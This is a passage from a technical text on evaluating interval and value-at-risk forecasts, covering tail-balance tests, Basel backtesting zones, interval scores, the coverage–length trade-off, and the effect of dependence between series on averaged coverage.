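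Boero, Smith and Wallis (2002), in *The Properties of Some Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, study a formal version of this diagnosis. With four equally probable classes, the chi-squared statistic splits into three independent parts. One compares the lower half of the distribution with the upper half (location), another compares the middle two classes with the outer two (scale), and the third compares the first and third quarters with the second and fourth (skewness). They show that this split generally fails when the classes have unequal probabilities, contrary to an earlier published claim.

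Their simulations also suggest that skewness is hard to detect by counting how many observations fall in each class. With 150 observations from a moderately skewed distribution, the skewness part of a test with eight equal classes rejected normality in 16% of samples. Moving the class boundaries towards the tails, where the skewed and normal distributions differ more, raised this to 31%. The Jarque–Bera test, which uses the values themselves, rejected normality in 53%.

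Errors of spread and skewness can occur together. The Bank of England publishes its inflation forecasts as fan charts, with shaded bands that widen with the horizon and can be skewed to one side. In a working paper, Wallis (2001) found that the current-quarter forecasts were well calibrated but the one-year-ahead forecasts were less so. The bands widened too quickly, and the Bank's concern about high inflation was not justified over the period. Bands that are too wide produce too few violations overall, and an overstated upside risk makes upper violations rarer than the forecast implies.

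The last row of the table has the same rates as the off-centre interval because it is the same interval. If the forecaster promised 9% below and 1% above, the bounds are perfectly calibrated, though the interval is longer than necessary. Unequal tails are a fault only if the forecaster promised equal ones, which is not the case for, say, the shortest interval for a skewed outcome. Barigozzi and Hallin note that their quantile-based intervals can have equal or unequal tails. An evaluator therefore has to know the intended split before judging the violation rates. If the forecaster stated only "90%", unequal violation rates can suggest an error in the centre but cannot refute the claim.

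### The three-cell test

To test a stated split, count the outcomes below, inside and above the interval, and compare the counts $n_L$, $n_I$ and $n_U$ with their expected values. For an equal-tailed interval,

$$X^2_3 = \frac{(n_L - M\alpha/2)^2}{M\alpha/2} + \frac{(n_I - M(1-\alpha))^2}{M(1-\alpha)} + \frac{(n_U - M\alpha/2)^2}{M\alpha/2}.$$

If the interval is right and the outcomes are independent over time, this statistic is approximately chi-squared with two degrees of freedom, because two of the counts determine the third. The 5% critical value is therefore again 5.99.

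In 200 forecasts, on average 18 outcomes fall below the off-centre interval, 180 fall inside it and 2 fall above it. For an equal-tailed 90% interval, the averages should be 10, 180 and 10.

| | Below | Inside | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 18 | 180 | 2 |
| Expected | 10 | 180 | 10 |
| Contribution to the statistic | 6.4 | 0 | 6.4 |

The three-cell test statistic is 12.8, with a p-value of 0.002, so the test rejects the interval. The unconditional coverage statistic for the same record is exactly zero. Counts vary from sample to sample, but with 200 forecasts the three-cell test rejects this interval about nine times in ten. If the nominal tail probabilities were 9% and 1%, the expected counts would be 18, 180 and 2, and the three-cell statistic would be zero.

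Rearranging the formula shows what the extra cell adds:

$$X^2_3 = \frac{(n_L - n_U)^2}{M\alpha} + \frac{M(\hat{c} - (1-\alpha))^2}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

The right-hand term is the Pearson statistic for unconditional coverage, and the left-hand term measures only the imbalance between the tails. Each has one degree of freedom, so an evaluator can report them separately to show whether a rejection comes from the number of misses or from how they are split between the tails.

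A simple exact test can also check for this imbalance. If the tails are equal, each miss is as likely to fall below the interval as above it, like a coin flip, whatever the true coverage. Among 20 misses, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 2 then has a probability of 0.0004. The least uneven split of 20 misses that the test rejects at the 5% level is 15 to 5.

Pearson chi-squared tests on contingency tables can replace the likelihood-ratio tests of coverage and independence. Wallis (2002), in *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts*, recast the tests this way, extended them to forecasts of a whole distribution, and added exact p-values for small samples. Exact values matter for the invented record of 100 forecasts in the previous section. When its hits and misses are tabulated by whether the previous forecast hit or missed, the Pearson statistic for independence is 18.4 and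 the likelihood ratio is 12.8. The chi-squared approximation gives p-values of 0.00002 and 0.0003 respectively. With the row and column totals fixed, the exact probability under independence of six or more misses straight after misses is 0.0005. The Pearson approximation overstates the evidence because the expected count in that cell is only 1.5.

A three-by-three table of yesterday's position against today's (below, inside or above the interval) extends the independence test to tails. It can detect a fault that does not show up in the hits alone. Suppose the forecaster's centre is 0.5 too high for several months and then 0.5 too low for several months, always with a half-width of 1.84. The lower and upper violation rates each average 5%, and the chance of a hit is 90% every day, so the record passes the three-cell test and the hits satisfy Christoffersen's condition with respect to past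 hits. But after a lower violation, the chance of another the next day is 8.2% and the chance of an upper one is 1.7%, when both should be 5%.

Adjacent misses are rare, so it helps to compare each miss with the previous one, however long ago it occurred. If the spells are long, about 83% of misses fall on the same side as the previous miss, compared with 50% for correct intervals. With 20 misses in 200 forecasts, about 16 of the 19 successive pairs would be on the same side, instead of 9 or 10.

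### Value-at-risk as a one-sided interval

Some users care about only one tail. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a bank's trading portfolio should exceed with only a small stated probability over a given period. A one-day 99% VaR of $10 million means a forecast 1% probability that tomorrow's loss will exceed $10 million. *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models* (Lopez, 1999) treats VaR as an interval forecast of the lower tail. The interval runs from a loss of $10 million to an unlimited gain, so all of $\alpha$ lies below it. Bank supervisors call a lower violation an exception.

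The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, uses exceptions to check banks' risk models. Its *Internal models approach*, in the version effective since January 2023, requires a bank to compare its one-day 99% VaR with its results over the past 12 months, or 250 trading days. The bank does this for its actual profit or loss and for a hypothetical one, calculated as if it had kept the previous evening's positions. It counts the exceptions in each series, including any day with a missing figure, and reports the larger count.

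The count puts the bank in one of three zones, which determine a multiplier in its capital requirement.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Increase over the green zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | none |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | 13% |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | 17% |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | 22% |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | 25% |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | 28% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 33% |

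In the red zone the supervisor raises the multiplier automatically and may forbid the bank to use its model. Lopez describes the original scheme, which American regulators began to enforce in 1998. It had the same cut-offs, with multipliers from 3 to 4 applied to VaR itself. The later Basel III rules base capital on expected shortfall, the average loss on days when the loss exceeds VaR, but the bank-wide check still counts VaR exceptions.

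The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains the cut-offs and tabulates binomial probabilities for models of different quality. Grouping these probabilities by zone gives the following chances.

| True coverage of the "99%" VaR | Expected exceptions | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
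| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

An accurate model almost never reaches the red zone, so a red result is strong evidence against the model. A green result is much weaker evidence for it. A bank whose losses exceed VaR twice as often as they should, giving 98% coverage instead of 99%, still has a 44% chance of being in the green zone. The Committee describes the chance of accepting an inaccurate model there as small, which fits a model with 96% coverage better than one with 98%. The Committee concluded that no single cut-off keeps the chances of rejecting an accurate model and accepting an inaccurate one both low, so it created an amber zone in which supervisors ask for more information.

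These probabilities assume independent days and a single series of results. Because the bank reports the larger of two counts, an accurate model's chance of five or more exceptions is at least 10.8%, and higher if the two series have exceptions on different days. If volatility is persistent and the model reacts slowly, exceptions also cluster, and a bank with the correct long-run exception rate can enter the red zone after one turbulent month.

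The Committee intended the higher multipliers to bring a faulty model back to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days correspond to 98% coverage. For normal returns, the 99% quantile is 13% further from the mean than the 98% quantile, and the multiplier also rises by 13%, from 1.50 to 1.70. Ten exceptions correspond to 96% coverage, for which the normal calculation and the rule both give a 33% increase. The Committee names fat tails, meaning extreme losses more frequent than under a normal distribution, as an important factor in its choice. But increases this close to the normal calculation leave little margin for them.

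### Why tail rates need so many forecasts

The standard error formula used for coverage, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/M}$ for a true rate $p$, also applies to each tail. A tail's standard error is smaller than that of coverage in percentage points but much larger as a fraction of the rate. The right-hand column gives the number of independent forecasts needed to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the rate.

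| Quantity | True rate | Standard error, 250 forecasts | Relative to the rate | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of a 90% interval | 90% | 1.9 points | 2% | 11 |
| Misses of a 90% interval | 10% | 1.9 points | 19% | 900 |
| One tail of a 90% interval | 5% | 1.4 points | 28% | 1,900 |
| Exceptions of a 99% VaR | 1% | 0.6 points | 63% | 9,900 |

Relative error matters because users of a bound want to know whether the chance of an outcome beyond it is 1% or 2%. For daily VaR, 9,900 forecasts would take about 40 years of trading. Pooling many series helps less than one would expect from the number of cells, because a market-wide fall pushes many series below their lower bounds at once, which makes one-sided violations more strongly correlated than misses in general.

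### Pooling several thresholds

A violation count records only which side of a limit each outcome fell on. Adding limits recovers some of the lost information. Suppose the interval has the correct width but its centre is 0.2 too high. The three-cell test needs about 540 forecasts for an 80% chance of rejecting it. If the forecaster also issues a 50% interval around the same centre, the two intervals divide outcomes into five cells, and the five-cell test needs about 330 forecasts. A test of whether the average forecast error is zero, which uses the errors themselves, needs about 200.

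*Multinomial VaR Backtests* (Kratz, Lok and McNeil, 2016) applies the idea within the tail by dividing the worst 2.5% of outcomes into equal slices. With four slices, the thresholds are the 97.5%, 98.125%, 98.75% and 99.375% levels, and each day's result is the number of thresholds that the loss exceeded, from 0 to 4. If the model is right, the counts of these results follow a multinomial distribution, which extends the binomial to more than two outcomes. The test statistic is the same sum of squared differences as before, with five cells.

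Pooling gains power because starting at 97.5% instead of 99% raises the expected number of exceptions in 250 days from 2.5 to 6.25, and because the higher thresholds show how large the losses were. Suppose a bank has eight exceptions at the 97.5% level, an unremarkable number that gives a Pearson statistic of 0.5. If six of the eight losses also exceeded the 99.375% level, where 1.6 are expected, and the three slices between the two levels held one, none and one, the five-cell statistic would be 14.6.

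Each slice has an expected count of only 1.6, so the ordinary critical value of 9.49 is too low. Kratz and colleagues recommend a correction by Nass, which matches the mean and variance of the statistic more closely and raises the critical value here to about 10.3. In their simulations, tests with four or more thresholds were much more powerful than single-threshold tests at detecting faulty loss models. The Nass version kept its size close to the intended level for any number of thresholds. A likelihood-ratio version was very powerful but rejected correct models slightly too often in small samples. Kratz and colleagues do not claim that their tests match those based on each loss's exact position in the forecast distribution, which need the bank's full forecast rather than a few quantiles.

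The thresholds also indirectly check expected shortfall, because the average of the four VaRs approximates it. For a normal distribution, this average is 2.19 standard deviations, while the expected shortfall at 97.5% is 2.34. The average is 6% too low because it includes nothing beyond the 99.375% quantile. A model could therefore pass the test and still inaccurately estimate the most extreme losses.

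Kratz and colleagues add up the thresholds exceeded, which gives each threshold the same weight and discards the separate record for each. Khalaf, Leccadito and Urga (2022), in *Multilevel and Tail Risk Management*, instead run a test at every threshold and combine the results. A loss beyond the 99% level is also beyond the 97.5% level, so violations at nested thresholds are strongly dependent, and an evaluator cannot treat the separate p-values as independent evidence.

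Khalaf and colleagues solve this by simulation. If the model is correct, the number of thresholds exceeded each day has known probabilities and is independent from day to day. The evaluator draws that number for every day, which determines the violations at each threshold, and repeats this to produce many simulated records. As with a single series, comparing the observed statistic with the simulated ones gives an exact p-value without any assumption about the distribution of returns. This works for any statistic that depends only on the violations, including regressions that check whether past violations predict new ones. In their simulations, the combined tests had more power than existing ones, particularly in small samples. They also applied the tests to Bloomberg's risk figures for exchange-traded funds and found that a wide range of models did not adequately capture tail risk.

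## Interval length and its trade-off with coverage

A forecaster can raise coverage and lower both tail violation rates by issuing longer intervals, so these rates mean little without the interval lengths. Length has no target value, so it is useful only for comparing methods, and that comparison is easy only when the methods have equal coverage.

### Average and median length

The median length, the middle value of a series' $M$ sorted lengths, can differ from the average. In the earlier example, a return has a standard deviation of 1% on calm days, which make up 80% of the record, and 2.5% on turbulent days. A forecaster who knows which kind of day is coming issues 90% intervals that are 3.29 percentage points long on calm days and 8.22 on turbulent days. Their average length is 4.28 and their median length is 3.29. For the forecaster who always issues ±2.18%, both are 4.36.

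Both forecasters cover 90% of outcomes on average, and their average lengths differ by only 2%, so a table of coverage and average length would make them look almost equally good. The median length shows that the first forecaster's intervals are much shorter on a typical day, but it would stay the same if that forecaster's intervals on turbulent days were twice as long.

The median length is also useful when some intervals are unbounded, as in adaptive conformal prediction. A single unbounded interval makes the average length infinite, but the median stays finite as long as fewer than half the intervals are unbounded.

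### Series in different units

Units can affect which of two methods has the shorter average interval across several series, though not which is shorter on a single series. Suppose a method's 90% intervals are 3 points long for a utility stock and 12 points long for a technology stock. Another method's intervals are 20% shorter for the utility stock and 10% longer for the technology stock. The average length rises from 7.5 to 7.8 points, although the average of the two percentage changes is a 5% reduction. The technology stock has more weight in the raw average because it is more volatile. If one series were in dollars and another in percentages, the raw average would have no meaning.

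One remedy is to divide each series' interval lengths by its standard deviation, preferably computed on the data used to fit the model so that the scale does not depend on the outcomes being evaluated. *Think Before You Forecast* (Liang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports lengths in such units for six datasets.

Interval widths are also often divided by the range of the outcomes, as in the normalized average width in *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026). The range grows with the sample, since longer records contain more extreme values. For normal outcomes it averages about 5.0 standard deviations in 100 observations and 6.5 in 1,000. The same correct 90% interval therefore has a normalized width of 66% in the short record and 51% in the long one. A single outlier can also shrink the normalized widths of every method on that series.

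A third approach is to divide each method's result by a benchmark's result on the same series and average the ratios, for which the geometric mean is the right choice. If method A's intervals are half as long as B's on one series and twice as long on another, the geometric mean of the ratios is 1 whichever method is the benchmark. The arithmetic mean is 1.25 either way, which makes each method's intervals look 25% longer than the other's.

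For positive outcomes, an evaluator can take logarithms of the bounds and outcomes. An interval from 90 to 110 then has the same length as one from 900,000 to 1,100,000. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of quantitative forecasts by language models, uses logarithms because questions with very large answers would otherwise dominate the average.

Each of these scales determines how much weight each series receives, and there is no agreed rule for interval forecasts. Askanazi and colleagues suggest that standardization may help but leave the details to future research.

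### Prefer the shortest, if coverage is right

When two methods have correct coverage, the usual advice is to prefer the one with the shorter average length. Its intervals locate the outcome more precisely, presumably because the forecaster used better information.

Askanazi and colleagues justify the rule with a game. The forecaster tries to minimize the interval's length plus a penalty for covering too little, and an opponent sets the weight on that penalty anywhere from zero to infinity. If the interval covers less than $1-\alpha$, the opponent makes the weight infinite. If it covers more, the opponent sets the weight to zero, so the forecaster gains nothing from the extra length. The forecaster's best choice is therefore the shortest interval with coverage of exactly $1-\alpha$.

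The game also shows that the rule cannot rank an interval that covers 89% against one that covers 40%, because both incur an infinite loss. It also doesn't help evaluators choose between an 88% interval and a 91% interval that is 6% longer, which is the kind of choice they usually face. In an extreme case from Liang and colleagues, by far the shortest of the nominal 90% intervals had an average length of 0.31 standard deviations but covered 31% of outcomes. The intervals from a standard conformal method averaged 2.17 standard deviations and covered 90%.

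In practice, evaluators allow some shortfall in coverage. Schweizer and colleagues accept empirical coverage down to 1.645 standard errors below nominal, which is 86.6% for 216 forecasts at the 90% level. This is reasonable, but it favours methods that cover slightly too little. For normal outcomes, an interval with 87% coverage is 8% shorter than one with 90% coverage, so it will often pass the check and then rank better on length.

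### The exchange rate between length and coverage

If the outcome is normally distributed, an interval that extends $h$ standard deviations on each side of the mean covers it with probability $2\Phi(h)-1$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Making the interval 1% longer adds about $2\varphi(h) \times 0.01h$ to the coverage, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. For a 90% interval, $h = 1.645$ and $\varphi(h) = 0.103$, so the gain is about 0.34 percentage points.

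| Nominal coverage | Half-width in standard deviations | Coverage gained from 1% more length | Length saved by giving up one point of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.28 | 0.45 points | 2.2% |
| 90% | 1.64 | 0.34 points | 2.8% |
| 95% | 1.96 | 0.23 points | 4.0% |
| 99% | 2.58 | 0.07 points | 9.7% |

This exchange rate lets us compare methods with different coverage. Suppose method A covers 87% of outcomes with an average length of 5.7, and method B covers 91% with 6.2. Stretching A's intervals to 90% coverage multiplies their length by 1.645/1.514 and gives 6.19. Shrinking B's intervals to 90% gives 6.02. B's intervals are therefore better, although A's are shorter as issued.

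The adjustment depends on the shape of the distribution. For a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the normal, making a 90% interval 1% longer adds only 0.23 percentage points of coverage. Sampling error in coverage also carries over into the adjustment. With 100 independent forecasts, the standard error of 3 points corresponds to about 9% of length under the normal, which is larger than many of the differences that published comparisons report.

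The exchange rate also explains when a forecaster can shorten intervals by randomizing. Min, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*, describe two doctors who predict recovery times. Records show that 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient "0 to 4 years". Bob tells a random three-quarters of patients "0 to 5 years" and the rest "0 to 0", which means they will recover at once. Both cover 60% of patients, but Bob's intervals average 3.75 years and Alice's average 4, so Bob scores better.

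The trick works because Bob gets a third more coverage for a quarter more length. It fails for a normal outcome at the 90% level, where 1% more coverage (0.9 points) requires about 2.7% more length. In a simulation by Min and colleagues, the noise had two separate peaks, so a 90% interval had to span both, and a little more coverage then needed little extra length. Randomization cut the average length from 22.9 to 22.6 while coverage stayed at about 91%. Min and colleagues propose checking how much a method's interval for the same case varies from run to run.

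### Deriving the interval score

To combine length and coverage in a single score, an evaluator must set a penalty for observations that fall outside the interval. The penalty should give a forecaster the best expected score for reporting the correct quantiles.

Suppose the forecaster pays the length of the interval plus $k$ times the distance by which the outcome misses it. Raising the upper bound by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ costs $\varepsilon$ in length for certain. It saves $k\varepsilon$ whenever the outcome lies above the bound, which happens with probability $P(Y>u)$. The forecaster should therefore raise the bound as long as $k\,P(Y>u)$ is greater than 1 and stop when the two sides balance, at $P(Y>u)=1/k$. For an equal-tailed interval this probability should be $\alpha/2$, so $k = 2/\alpha$. The same argument applies to the lower bound. The result is the interval score, which Winkler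 introduced in 1972:

$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,(\text{distance of the miss}),$$

where the distance is $l-y$ below the interval, $y-u$ above it and zero inside. Lower scores are better. At the 90% level, each unit of length costs 1 and each unit of miss costs 20.

For the stock interval from −3.0% to +3.1%, a return inside the interval scores 6.1, a return of −3.1% scores 8.1 and a return of −20% scores 346.1. Intervals with unequal tails need a different penalty on each side. If an interval is meant to leave 9% of returns below it and 1% above, the penalty per percentage point should be 1/0.09 = 11.1 for lower misses and 1/0.01 = 100 for upper ones.

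*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) splits the score into the interval's length and separate penalties for outcomes below and above the interval. The table applies this split to 90% intervals for a standard normal outcome. The last row is the interval from the previous section whose excess length hides its misplaced centre.

| Interval | Coverage | Length | Penalty below | Penalty above | Expected score |
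|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1.645 (correct) | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 4.13 |
| ±2.0 | 95.4% | 4.00 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 4.34 |
| ±1.3 | 80.6% | 2.60 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 4.42 |
| −1.34 to 2.34 | 90.0% | 3.68 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 4.58 |

The off-centre interval has exactly the right coverage but the worst score, worse even than that of an interval that covers only 81%. A coverage test would reverse that order, and so would choosing the shortest interval with correct coverage, which rules out the 81% interval. The score penalises length and the distance of misses, so coverage affects it only through them. An evaluator who needs the stated coverage to hold may reasonably disagree with this ranking.

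The score also distinguishes between the two forecasters who faced calm and turbulent days, although their coverage and average length were nearly identical. The forecaster who adjusts for volatility has an expected score of 5.36, and the one who always issues ±2.18% has 6.64, which is 24% worse.

The score changes little near the optimum. An interval 10% too short covers 86% of outcomes, but its expected score is only 1.5% worse than the correct interval's. A small difference in average score between two methods may therefore accompany a noticeable difference in coverage, and it needs a formal test before anyone draws conclusions from it.

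### The dispute over shortest intervals

The interval score assumes that the forecaster was aiming at particular quantiles. Askanazi and colleagues ask what an evaluator can do without knowing them. They imagine a researcher who receives two long records of intervals labelled "90%" and has to say which is better. They set two requirements for a loss function in this situation:

- It should trade length against coverage, should never favour arbitrarily short intervals that cover almost nothing, and should have its lowest expected value at the shortest interval with correct coverage.
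- The researcher should be able to compute it without knowing the true distribution of the outcomes or the quantiles that the forecasters used.

A natural loss function adds $\lambda$ for each unit of length and subtracts 1 when the interval contains the outcome, so the expected loss is $\lambda \times \text{length} - \text{coverage}$. Suppose the outcome is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. A forecaster who reports the single point 0 has zero length and zero coverage, for a loss of 0. The correct 90% interval has an expected loss of $3.29\lambda\sigma - 0.9$. When $\sigma$ is large enough, this is positive and the single point has the lower loss, a result known as Casella's paradox.

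With $\lambda = 0.103$ and $\sigma = 1$, the 90% interval has the lowest expected loss. If $\sigma$ doubles and $\lambda$ stays the same, the best interval covers only 75%, and above $\sigma = 3.9$ it is a single point. Minimizing the loss therefore lowers coverage just when the outcome becomes harder to predict. Casella, Hwang and Robert suggested replacing length with a measure of size that levels off for long intervals. This keeps the best interval from shrinking to a point, but its coverage still depends on $\lambda$ and on the distribution.

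Askanazi and colleagues also try capping the penalty that the opponent in their game can set for missing coverage, with length measured in logarithms. If one percentage point of missing coverage is penalized as much as 1% of length, a forecaster at the 95% level gains by undercovering, because giving up a point of coverage shortens the interval by 4%. They conclude that a penalty of about 5% of length per point would prevent this for a normal outcome. But that figure comes from the trade-off between coverage and length under a normal distribution, so the researcher is again relying on knowledge of the distribution.

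The interval score avoids both problems but can fail to rank the shortest interval first. Askanazi and colleagues show this with a Beta(1,10) distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and has its highest density at 0. At the 75% level, $\alpha = 0.25$ and the score rises by 8 for each unit by which the outcome misses the interval. The first two rows are from their example, and the third adds the correct equal-tailed interval.

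| Interval | Coverage | Length | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest 75% interval, 0 to 0.129 | 75% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Equal-tailed interval with both bounds too high, 0.023 to 0.214 | 70% | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Correct equal-tailed interval, 0.013 to 0.188 | 75% | 0.17 | 0.26 |

The second interval scores better than the first, although it is longer and covers less. A forecaster who gives the shortest interval with correct coverage can therefore score worse than one who achieves neither aim. Askanazi and colleagues see this as a reason to give up interval forecasts and ask for the whole predictive distribution, for which good scores exist.

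The score works as intended, but it targets the equal-tailed interval rather than the shortest one. The upper bound of an equal-tailed 75% interval should leave 12.5% of outcomes above it, while the shortest interval leaves 25%. Askanazi and colleagues attribute the result to the forecaster and the researcher having different targets.

Brehmer and Gneiting show that every suitable score for equal-tailed intervals is essentially a sum of one score for each quantile. Apart from rescaling, the interval score is the only one that also treats the two sides alike and stays the same when a constant is added to the bounds and the outcome. Applying an increasing function to the bounds and outcomes before scoring, such as the logarithm in *QuantSightBench*, gives another valid score, but adding a constant to the original values can change it.

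They prove that no such score exists for shortest intervals under many practically relevant classes of distributions. An example they take from earlier work shows why. Distribution A spreads 90% of its probability evenly over 0 to 1 and the rest over 2 to 5, so its shortest 90% interval is 0 to 1. Distribution B spreads 90% over 0 to 2 and the rest over 2 to 5, so its shortest 90% interval is 0 to 2. In a mixture of the two with 99.9% weight on A, the range from 0 to 1 holds slightly less than 90%, and the shortest 90% interval jumps to 0 to 2.

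A valid score would have to give 0 to 1 a strictly better expected value under A. Expected scores change smoothly with the mixture weights, so for a small enough weight on B the score would still favour 0 to 1, which is then the wrong answer. No score can therefore be valid for a target that jumps like this.

Their general proof needs distributions with gaps next to the shortest interval, so it leaves open the case of normal mixtures, which have no gaps. Until someone settles that case, an evaluator has no established score for shortest intervals and should ask forecasters for equal-tailed ones. This does not help with intervals already published with only the label "90%". Shortest intervals also depend on the scale of measurement. For a positive quantity, squaring the bounds of the shortest interval does not in general give the shortest interval for the square, whereas squaring the quantiles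 does give the quantiles of the square.

Brehmer and Gneiting also consider forecasters who must all issue intervals of the same fixed length and try to cover as many outcomes as possible. In that case, counting hits is a valid score, and essentially the only one, so coverage alone can rank the forecasters.

### Home-made mixtures of coverage and length

Some researchers combine coverage and length in formulas of their own. The best known is the coverage-width criterion, which Khosravi and co-authors introduced for prediction intervals from neural networks. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) gives it as

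$$CWC = W\left(1 + \mathbb{1}\{\hat{c} < 1-\alpha\}\; e^{\eta(1-\alpha-\hat{c})}\right),$$

where $W$ is the average length divided by the range of the outcomes, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when empirical coverage $\hat{c}$ is below nominal and 0 otherwise. Lower values are better. If coverage is at or above nominal, only the width counts. Below nominal, the penalty grows exponentially, usually with $\eta = 50$.

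The formula's penalty jumps as soon as coverage falls below the nominal level. For 100 forecasts at the 90% level, 90 hits bring no penalty, but 89 hits multiply the width by 2.65. Intervals with a normalized width of 0.2 and 89 hits therefore rank behind intervals with a width of 0.5 and 90 hits. Correct 90% intervals have fewer than 90 hits in 42% of such samples. In all of those samples, the criterion ranks them behind intervals twice as long, which cover 99.9% of outcomes and have an interval score about 60% worse.

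The width also multiplies the penalty, so a forecaster who always issues a single point gets a perfect value of zero. This loophole is narrow, since a very short interval with positive length still incurs a very large penalty. The criterion also ignores how far outcomes fall outside the interval.

Pinson and Tastu (2014) challenged the criterion in a published discussion of two papers on wind power, and Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) replied. *Deep interval prediction model with gradient descend optimization method* (2019) gives a case where the original formula favours the worse of two intervals, and proposes a new version. The original formula is still used, for example as the primary evaluation metric in *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025).

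A score that combines coverage and length can also rank two methods differently depending on which other methods are compared. *Cross-World Assumption and Refining Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects* (2025) adds a width term, rescaled so that the shortest method gets 0 and the longest gets 1, to $2/\alpha$ times the coverage error. Suppose the target coverage is 90%, method A has length 4 and covers 88%, and method B has length 5 and covers 90%. If only these two are compared, A's loss is 0.4 and B's is 1. Adding a third method with length 10 lowers B's loss to 0.17, so B now ranks ahead of A, although neither has changed.

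Schweizer and colleagues note that the coverage-width criterion has drawn strong theoretical criticism, and they start from the interval score. To penalize undercoverage more heavily, they multiply the penalty for misses by a factor that grows once coverage falls below their tolerance. In a very large sample, the interval of ±1.3 would score about 7.4 instead of 4.42 and drop behind the off-centre interval, while the correct equal-tailed interval would still come first. In small samples, however, forecasters can partly protect themselves from the extra penalty by making their intervals slightly too long. If undercoverage is especially harmful, it is simpler to ask for 95% intervals, for which the ordinary score adds 40 for each unit by which an outcome misses the interval.

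Reporting the measures side by side avoids these problems. *Interpretable models for forecasting high-dimensional functional time series* (Shang and Jiménez-Varón, 2026) reports coverage, coverage error and the interval score together for forecasts of Japanese mortality rates by prefecture and sex.

### Width or placement in forecasts of revised inflation

An interval forecast can score better because its length or its position improves, and *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data* (July 2026) separates the two effects. It forecasts whether US inflation is speeding up or slowing down, as measured after the statistical agencies' next annual update, so the forecast error combines the error in predicting the first published figure with the later revision to that figure. It evaluates the forecasts on 134 outcomes from 2022 to 2025 for four price measures, the headline and core versions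 of the consumer price index and the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) index.

The first method assumes that the forecast error and the revision are independent. The second, a "dependence-robust" method, makes no assumption about how they are related and limits the probability in each tail to 5% in the worst case. The third is a benchmark that models successive releases jointly, with volatility that changes over time. These results are for 90% intervals, with the first two methods weighting all past forecast errors equally. Severe misses are misses of more than half a percentage point.

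| Method | Outcomes covered, of 134 | Severe misses | Average length | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 125 (93%) | 5 | 2.71 | 3.47 |
| Joint benchmark | 124 (93%) | 4 | 4.01 | 4.64 |
| Dependence-robust | 131 (98%) | 1 | 4.47 | 4.62 |

The dependence-robust intervals miss three outcomes and the independence intervals miss nine, but the dependence-robust intervals are 65% longer and their score is 33% worse. If forecast errors were normally distributed, raising coverage from 93% to 98% would require intervals only about 25% longer, though there are too few misses for a precise comparison.

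The equal-width check tests whether the robust method contributes anything besides length. At each date, it builds a hybrid interval with the midpoint of the independence interval and the length of the robust interval. These hybrids match the robust method's coverage and score for both PCE measures and come close for the two consumer price measures, so most of the extra coverage comes from the added length. A user who fears large misses may still want the protection, but could get nearly all of it by widening the independence intervals to the same length.

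The study's main method shows the opposite pattern. It learns how agencies revise their figures from the full history of past releases, including periods without recorded forecasts. For core PCE inflation, fitting the method to the full history instead of only the periods with recorded forecasts reduces the interval score from 5.03 to 2.67. Moving the midpoints while keeping the old lengths reduces the score to about 3.1, so most of the gain comes from placement. The contributions of the midpoints and lengths depend on which is changed first, so the study averages the results from both orders.

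When this method gives more weight to recent forecast errors, it covers 124 of the 134 outcomes, as many as the joint benchmark, with intervals about a third shorter. It is therefore clearly better than the benchmark under the shortest-interval rule, and it also has a better interval score.

The 134 outcomes provide less evidence than 134 independent outcomes would, because successive monthly outcomes share price data, each annual update revises several months at once, and headline and core inflation include many of the same prices. Only 21 of the outcomes are for core PCE inflation, and a few large misses account for most of the gain there.

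## What dependence between series does to an averaged coverage rate

The 134 inflation outcomes contain less information than their number suggests because many of them reflect the same price data. Panels of stocks have the same problem on a larger scale. An evaluator with one year of daily 90% intervals for 90 stocks has 250 dates and 22,500 hits and misses. The usual reading of the overall coverage rate goes as follows:

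1. If the intervals are correct, every cell of the grid is a hit with probability $1-\alpha$.
2. The cells are independent of one another.
3. The overall coverage rate therefore has a standard error of $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/(nM)}$.

The formula gives a standard error of 0.2 percentage points for this panel, but it assumes that the cells are independent. Correct intervals guarantee only the hit probability, not independence, and the returns of 90 stocks on one day are far from independent. If the forecast errors of every pair of stocks have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.8 points. A coverage rate of 89% is then a little over one standard error below nominal, rather than five.

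### Why correct intervals can miss together

Christoffersen's condition applies to one row of the grid. Barigozzi and Hallin define correct coverage the same way, as a 90% chance of a hit for stock $i$ given that stock's own past returns. The condition allows any dependence between two stocks' hits on the same day.

Alphabet, for example, has two classes of listed shares, GOOG and GOOGL, whose prices move almost in step. If a forecaster issued perfect 90% intervals for both, each row of hits and misses would pass every test of coverage and independence. But the two rows would be nearly identical, so the second would add almost no information.

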